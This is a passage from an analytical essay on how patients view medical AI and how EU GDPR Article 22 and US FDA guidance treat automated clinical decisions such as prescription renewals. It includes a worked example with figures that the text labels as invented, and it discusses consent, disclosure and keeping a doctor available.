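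In the same survey, 42.9% of patients agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, though only about 20% had chosen an option that gave AI at least as much authority as doctors. At least a fifth of patients therefore wanted a doctor to have the final say but would also trust AI with a vital decision. A hospital would be wrong to treat the 72.9% as opponents of automation.

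Patients also disagreed about which mistakes an AI should avoid. Given three options, 46.5% preferred an AI that misses almost nothing but often gives false alarms, and 36.3% preferred one that rarely gives false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. The rest wanted a balance. A screening programme has to set one threshold for everyone, so it will go against what many of the people it screens prefer.

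The wording of a question can greatly change the result. Only 6.6% of the hospital patients wanted doctors to work without AI. But when *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) asked 524 US adults whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor using only their own expertise. Another 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnosed first and then used AI to confirm, and 7.8% chose AI followed by a doctor's review. The survey did not offer AI alone as an option.

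Kirchberger did not tell respondents how accurate the AI was, so they may have imagined an inaccurate one. Neither sample represents the wider population. The hospitals surveyed whoever was willing, and about half of those respondents were in radiology departments. Kirchberger used a commercial panel in which two-thirds of respondents were men and about half had household incomes of at least $125,000.

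Kirchberger's respondents also doubted that doctors would provide the protection they wanted. Four in five were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning it (automation bias). Studies of how often clinicians catch wrong advice suggest that this concern is reasonable.

People with cancer hold views similar to those of other respondents, although they have more at stake than most. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies with 2,114 patients. In the nine studies that compared doctors, AI and a combination, most patients preferred doctors who used AI. Some would trust AI alone if it diagnosed more accurately. Patients worried about having less time with their doctor and about who would be responsible for mistakes.

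Fewer than 5% of these patients were known to have cancer that had spread. Hilbers and colleagues point out that such patients may have a different fear, that AI will predict a short life and recommend less treatment than they want. A survey of mostly people with early cancer could easily miss this fear.

### Preferences differ by task

People who would let software track their blood sugar may still want a person to help them choose a treatment. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, Martini, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with diabetes in New Zealand to rate separate tasks from 1 (clinician only) to 5 (AI only), with 3 meaning both equally.

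| Task | Average preference | Already use AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and tracking data | 3.48 | 58% |
| Interpreting data | 3.25 | 50% |
| Managing diet and exercise | 3.26 | 21% |
| Taking medicines correctly | 2.90 | 32% |
| Getting advice and deciding on treatment | 2.77 | 25% |
| Reflecting on goals, beliefs and values | 2.54 | 9% |

The averages are all fairly close to 3, so the preferences are mild. The sample was tiny, most respondents were women, and the researchers recruited through diabetes groups and social media.

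Automated insulin delivery is hard to place in these categories because it interprets data, which respondents were happy to leave to AI, but also makes a treatment decision every five minutes. Someone who wants a doctor to choose between two drugs may not want to be consulted at 3 a.m. about a fraction of a unit of insulin. Surveys that ask about "treatment" in general can't distinguish between these two kinds of decision.

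Kühne and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey of 438 people having their retinas screened for diabetic damage. Of these, 78% were comfortable with AI, but most still preferred a clinician to be involved. That preference could be a problem for clinics that use software to clear patients without a specialist, unless they can explain what happens after a doubtful or positive result.

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality in Doctor-Supervised Use*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) studied 36 patients in Berlin who were discussing a planned hip replacement, a setting where conversation is itself part of the care. On average, the patients preferred a doctor who gave poorer information to an AI that gave significantly better information without a doctor, but only slightly to moderately.

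This is weak evidence of what patients would accept. The paper labels the two options inconsistently, so readers have to rely on the researchers' own account of which one patients preferred. The patients were choosing a source of information, not someone to diagnose or treat them. The better AI was also hypothetical. When the researchers tested ChatGPT without the hospital's own documents, 15 of its 39 answers contained false or misleading statements.

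### The belief that machines overlook individuals

In a series of experiments reported in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), participants were less likely to use care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They were also less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was automated, so greater accuracy may attract fewer additional patients to an automated provider than to a doctor.

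The researchers traced this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the concern that a machine will take less account of a person's own characteristics and circumstances. A patient might accept that the AI is right about most people but suspect it is wrong about her.

Several of the experiments support this explanation. Longoni and colleagues report that people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. A general dislike of technology would not easily explain why people resisted AI for their own care but not for someone else's.

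The German experiment gives this account some further support, because people thought personalised care was less likely when the AI decided alone. But they also thought it was less likely when the AI made more mistakes or cost more, so their answers about personalised care may partly reflect general disapproval of the system.

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), a reply to a commentary on the 2019 experiments, Longoni and colleagues clarified that people resist AI when everything else is equal, and weigh this resistance against other features of the care. This agrees with the rash experiment, in which better accuracy could make up for much of the loss of a clinician. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), who wrote the commentary, then welcomed the clarification and praised the experiments, but warned that people could still miscite such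 research as evidence that accuracy does not matter.

The explanation suggests that patients would accept AI more readily if the care seemed more personal or if doctors verified and endorsed the AI's recommendations. Bonezzi recommends both approaches in a summary by NYU Stern, his business school. Either could raise patients' trust without making their care safer. Calling a system "personalised" does not supply a missing blood test result, and a doctor who signs every recommendation after a glance may reassure patients while catching few mistakes.

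### Health and region

In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 50.4% of patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26.0% of those in very poor health. This difference matters because AI would make more decisions about the sickest patients. The researchers suggest that depression and bad experiences of care could explain part of the difference.

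Kühne and colleagues found the opposite in Germany, where people who rated their health as worse than average objected less to AI deciding alone. The two groups are not really comparable, because one in five German respondents reported worse health than average, while only 1.5% of the hospital patients described their health as very poor. People with moderate illness may welcome automation that the most seriously ill distrust, but these two studies can't establish that.

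Attitudes also vary by region. AI alone was the first choice of 7.7% of patients in the Global South and 2.6% in the Global North. The figure was 3.5% in African hospitals and 7.1% in Asian ones, which suggests that a shortage of doctors may not fully explain the difference. Hilbers and colleagues likewise found more acceptance among cancer patients in Asia than in Europe or North America, and suggest that greater trust in technology and centralised health systems may explain this. Even in the Global South, 68.6% of patients wanted AI to help but doctors to decide.

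### What people do when AI offers something useful

Longoni and colleagues found that people were reluctant to use automated care in both real and hypothetical choices. However, several studies show people using it when it has a practical advantage.

The young people in the ACCESS trial in Baltimore got an eye examination without another appointment, the patients in the Rwandan referral trial got a faster result, and the people who built their own insulin systems slept more safely. The rash experiment and the hospital survey offered none of these advantages.

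None of these examples shows how often patients in general would choose AI alone. The young people in Baltimore and their families had agreed to take part in a trial, the Rwandan patients did not choose who read their images, and the people who built insulin systems were unusually motivated. Opt-out rates would be more informative, as long as patients understand what they are declining and can opt out without losing their place in the queue.

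### When the alternative is no doctor

Bracic and colleagues warn that a strong preference for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places with few clinicians. This warning holds only if people keep the same preference when no clinician is available. Their experiment did not test this, because respondents always chose between two visits at the same price and could not choose to go without care.

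Suppose a woman has had a painful rash for a week and the next appointment with a doctor is in a month. In the survey she might choose the visit with a clinician every time, but in practice she could use the AI today, wait for the appointment, or treat herself with what she has at home. She might choose the AI even though she would still prefer to see a doctor.

In the diabetes survey, people whose clinicians were more involved in their treatment decisions were less inclined to prefer AI for those decisions. This is weak evidence that contact with clinicians matters. The survey had only 48 respondents, and the analysis did not adjust for the type of diabetes or earlier experience with digital tools, so the link could have another cause. The hospital survey is even less useful here, since everyone who answered it had already reached a hospital.

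Utah's prescribing trials could provide better evidence. The state could publish how many patients who use AI renewals have a regular doctor, how long they would otherwise have waited, and how many return for another renewal. It could also report how many people leave when they learn that no doctor will check the prescription first. If people without a doctor stay and those with one leave, surveys showing that patients prefer a clinician would be of little help in deciding whether to offer the service where doctors are scarce.

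## Consent, refusal and how much patients' willingness should count

A patient's willingness to do without a clinician carries much more legal weight in Europe than in the United States. In the European Union, software that uses a patient's health data to make an important decision on its own usually needs that patient's explicit consent. Under US device law, the test is whether a clinician can check the software's advice, and the patient's willingness does not affect the result.

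### Article 22 and decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.

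The court reads Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anybody complains, although it is worded as a right. Software may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

The rule for health data is stricter, because a contract is not enough. Either the patient must give explicit consent, or a law must permit the use of the data for a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards for the patient. An online clinic couldn't justify automatic renewals of blood pressure tablets just because its customers had paid for a subscription. The UK has replaced Article 22 with several new articles, but one of them, *Restrictions on automated decision-making*, keeps much the same rule for health data.

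Article 22 fits a single decision, such as a prescription renewal, better than a closed-loop system. An insulin loop that resets the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a patient gains nothing by contesting one of them. Under an explanatory passage in the regulation, such automated decisions should not concern a child. If Article 22 covers insulin loops, which is unclear, that passage is hard to reconcile with the trials in which children benefited from them.

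### When a score counts as a decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

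The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

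The same gap could appear in medicine. Suppose a company sells software that scores how safe it is to renew a prescription, and a clinic has a doctor sign every renewal that scores well. If the doctor almost always follows the score, a court could treat the company's score as the decision. The German lawyer Thomas Helbing's guide, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, concludes that a person's purely formal confirmation is not enough to avoid Article 22.

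Heavy reliance on the software would be difficult to prove. The CJEU depended on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site. A high rate of agreement between doctors and software would not be enough, but a test with planted errors could help show whether doctors catch most of the errors, and so make the decision themselves, or approve them and add little to it.

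The European Commission has proposed relaxing Article 22. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so the ban remained in force.

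### How US law separates advice from devices

In 2016 the US Congress decided that some decision support software is not a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how it applies the law. Software falls outside the device rules only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as continuous readings from a glucose sensor.
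2. It works with medical information such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software that shows a doctor the current guideline for a patient's high blood pressure would normally meet all four, but software that reads retinal photographs or sets insulin doses from a sensor fails the first.

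Urgency also matters, because a clinician in a hurry can't check much and is more prone to automation bias. The FDA therefore regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but is more lenient about longer-term predictions. The law firm Covington complains in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency still has not explained when a decision is "time critical".

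The new guidance lets more products reach the market without FDA review, according to another law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Software that advises patients or their caregivers counts as a medical device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk products. A system that renewed blood pressure tablets by itself would probably be a device because it replaces a doctor's judgement and deals directly with the patient. The FDA has not applied this reading to Utah's trials.

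The table compares the two systems for three versions of the same software.

| What the software does | EU, Article 22 | US, FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the doctor the guideline for this patient's blood pressure | Does not apply, because the doctor decides | Not a device if the doctor can check the basis |
| Recommends renewal, and the doctor approves without really checking | Probably applies | May still escape the device rules if its design allows a proper check |
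| Renews the tablets with no clinician approving first | Applies, so the clinic needs explicit consent or a specific law | Probably a device |

The main difference is in the middle row. In Europe the result depends on how heavily people rely on the software in practice, while in the United States it depends more on what the manufacturer intends. A hospital whose doctors approve everything the software recommends could therefore have a problem under European law but not under US device law.

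European patients can usually refuse full automation, unless a law authorises it without their consent. US patients rely on a clinician who can check the software, or on the FDA's review of it. They can still refuse treatment under ordinary consent law, but the four criteria do not require anyone to tell them that software made the decision. For its own trial, Utah required Doctronic to tell patients that they were dealing with AI.

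### Why a patient's willingness should count

A patient who accepts automatic renewal bears most of the risk. She is the one who goes to hospital if the software renews a tablet that has begun to damage her kidneys, and who may have a stroke if the clinic won't use the software and she runs out of tablets.

Patients also value these outcomes differently. Blood pressure tablets lower the chance of a stroke but can cause dizziness and falls. A man of 50 whose father was disabled by a stroke may put up with a good deal of dizziness, while a woman of 85 who has already broken a hip may not.

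Banning automation can also leave a patient with no care at all. A ban would protect some of the adults in Utah who have no primary care provider from wrong prescription renewals, but it would also leave them unable to renew their prescriptions.

### Why willingness is not enough

Consent means little if patients do not understand the risk, and rare harms are hard to picture. With a new system, even the company that makes it may not know how often these harms occur. Patients can knowingly accept that uncertainty, even though they can't weigh the risk itself until it has been measured.

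Some patients doubt that they can judge AI. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* (2025), Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues interviewed 21 outpatients at a hospital in Basel and 21 professionals who worked with medical AI. Patients tended to see AI as inevitable and too complex for them to influence. Some deferred to experts, while others accepted or rejected AI as a whole according to their values. The study was small, and the interviews ended in May 2023, when people had much less experience with AI chatbots.

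This objection applies to ordinary medicine too. Most patients don't understand anaesthetic drugs, but they can consent to surgery because a doctor tells them what matters and answers their questions. Patients can sensibly rely on an expert who has no stake in the choice, but a patient using a fully automated service may have no adviser except the company that sells it.

Better information would not help people who accept poor terms for lack of an alternative. If a woman would otherwise run out of tablets, she may reasonably accept a service that makes many avoidable mistakes, or one that tries to rule out malpractice claims, as Doctronic's terms did. Her agreement shows that the service is better for her than nothing, but the company might still have been able to offer something safer at the same price.

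Some harms of automation fall on people who never agreed to it. If doctors lose skill because software handles most renewals, patients who insisted on a doctor will get worse care. The evidence of deskilling is still weak, but one patient's consent could not make that harm acceptable to another. Patients who accept the software can also help those who refuse it, by freeing doctors' time.

### Three rules for the same renewal

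Suppose 10,000 people take blood pressure tablets, and 2,000 of them have no doctor to renew their prescriptions. The figures below are invented to show how the rules differ. Over a year, renewals by a doctor lead to one serious harm per 1,000 patients, renewals by a careful AI service lead to three, renewals by a cheaper AI service that asks fewer questions lead to seven, and going without tablets leads to eight.

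Assume also that everyone without a doctor accepts AI when it is available, and that 40% of people who have one choose AI because it is quicker.

| Arrangement | Patients using AI | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| No AI renewals | 0 | 24 |
| Careful AI only for patients without a doctor | 2,000 | 14 |
| Careful AI for everyone | 10,000 | 30 |
| Patients choose, and the service is careful | 5,200 | 20 |
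| Patients choose, and the service is the cheaper one | 5,200 | 41 |
| Careful AI by default, and 10% of patients with a doctor opt out | 9,200 | 28 |

The first possible rule, individual consent alone, lets any company offer any service to a patient who agrees to it. This works fairly well with the careful service. It leads to about six more serious harms than if only patients without a doctor used AI, but those harms fall on people who accepted an extra risk of 2 in 1,000 a year to save time. If those people understood the risk, it is hard to call their choice a mistake.

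Consent alone fails when patients can't tell the two services apart. The cheaper service would then attract the same people and raise the total to 41 serious harms, far more than with no AI. Even well-informed patients without a doctor would accept the cheaper service if it were the only one, because seven harms per 1,000 is better than eight. The rule also doesn't cover people who can't consent, such as unconscious patients.

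Under the second rule, the regulator sets a minimum safety standard and patients choose among the services that meet it. A limit of four serious harms per 1,000 patients a year would allow the careful service and exclude the cheaper one, for a total of 20 harms.

The safety of AI has to be compared with that of the care, if any, that each group of patients would otherwise get. In this example, requiring AI to be at least as safe as a doctor would exclude both services, and patients without a doctor would then suffer 16 serious harms a year instead of six.

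Such a limit is also hard to enforce. To show that a service with a true rate of three per 1,000 is below four, a company would have to follow more than 11,000 patients for a year. Until the company has those data, the regulator can only require minimum precautions, such as a recent kidney test and a list of symptoms that always lead to escalation. These precautions do not guarantee a low rate of harm, but the regulator can check them from the first day.

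The third rule is a collective decision. A health system surveys its patients with a choice experiment, decides whether AI renewals should be the default, and lets people opt out. Of the three rules, only this one requires somebody to weigh the effects on other patients, including lost clinical skills and shorter queues. A health system can also negotiate better terms with a company than one patient can.

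The weakness of an opt-out system is that most people stay with the default. Suppose the survey finds that 70% of patients with a doctor would accept the extra risk for a faster renewal. The other 30%, or 2,400 people, would not. If only 800 people opt out, at least 1,600 get a service they would have refused if asked. The total would be 28 serious harms, more than with no AI, because the default moves thousands of people away from doctors who were safer.

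An opt-out would also be difficult under European law. Explicit consent must be expressly confirmed, for example in a signed statement or an electronic form, according to *When can we carry out this type of processing?* from the UK's data regulator, the ICO. Patients who simply do not opt out have not given explicit consent, so a health system would need a law that authorises the arrangement and serves a substantial public interest.

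The second rule seems best for blood pressure renewals, as long as the regulator allows for patients who have no doctor. Preference studies are more useful for setting the rule's limit than for assuming that individual patients agree. A survey could show how many serious harms people without a doctor would accept to avoid running out of tablets. An active choice by each patient then protects those who would accept fewer.

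### What consent must disclose

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people that it uses automated decisions of this kind and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the decision and its expected consequences. The ICO adds that a request for consent must explain that the decision will be entirely automated.

These duties do not expressly include the error rate or the information that the software lacks, which a patient renewing blood pressure tablets may need more than an account of the algorithm. In the United States, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians much of this material, including the results of validation studies and a warning about missing data. When no clinician is involved, the patient needs a short version of it. A notice might read:

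> Software will decide whether to renew your blood pressure tablets, and no doctor will check the decision first. The software has access to records of which medicines pharmacies have supplied to you, but not to your blood tests. Doctors checked its first 250 renewals and found no dangerous mistakes, but the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 12 in 1,000. You can ask for a doctor to decide instead, at the same price, within two days. If the software makes a mistake that harms you, the company is responsible.

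Doctronic would need to ask patients for consent again when the facts change. Patients who agreed to its service while a physician approved every renewal did not agree to renewals that a physician sees only afterwards, or never. A software update that changes which cases the system escalates could also call for new consent, but if the company asked after every small update, patients would soon click without reading.

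### Whether a doctor must remain available

Under Article 22, a patient who consents to an automated decision keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. The CJEU held that a law authorising such decisions must provide the same protections. These protections do little unless the person who intervenes has the authority and the medical information to change the decision. They also come too late for some kinds of automation. An insulin loop has already delivered a dose by the time the patient can contest it, so the patient needs a way to switch the loop off and a safe way to continue by hand.

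Some patients want the stronger right to choose a doctor from the start. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite research in which UK patients were comfortable with AI only if they could choose whether it was used and contest its decisions.

Keeping that choice open for renewals need not add much work for doctors, because they already handle the cases the system escalates. Suppose the 10,000 patients each request four renewals a year and the AI escalates 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did in its first five months. Doctors would then handle 11,200 requests a year. If one patient in ten refused AI altogether, that number would rise to about 14,100. At three minutes each, the extra requests would take less than three hours a week.

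A clinic that uses AI instead of doctors for renewals should keep a doctor available to patients who refuse, at the same price and with a similar wait. If refusing means a two-month delay, patients may agree only to avoid the wait.

Requiring services to offer every patient a doctor within two days would do harm where there are no doctors, because a service for a remote area might never open. It makes more sense there to require only a clinician whom patients can reach by phone if the software refuses them, makes a mistake or finds something urgent.

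Automation can itself cause a shortage of doctors. A health system might introduce AI renewals, let its doctors leave, and then argue that it has no human alternative to offer. To prevent this, a regulator could record how long patients waited for a doctor before AI renewals began, and require the health system to keep waits close to that level for patients who refuse AI.
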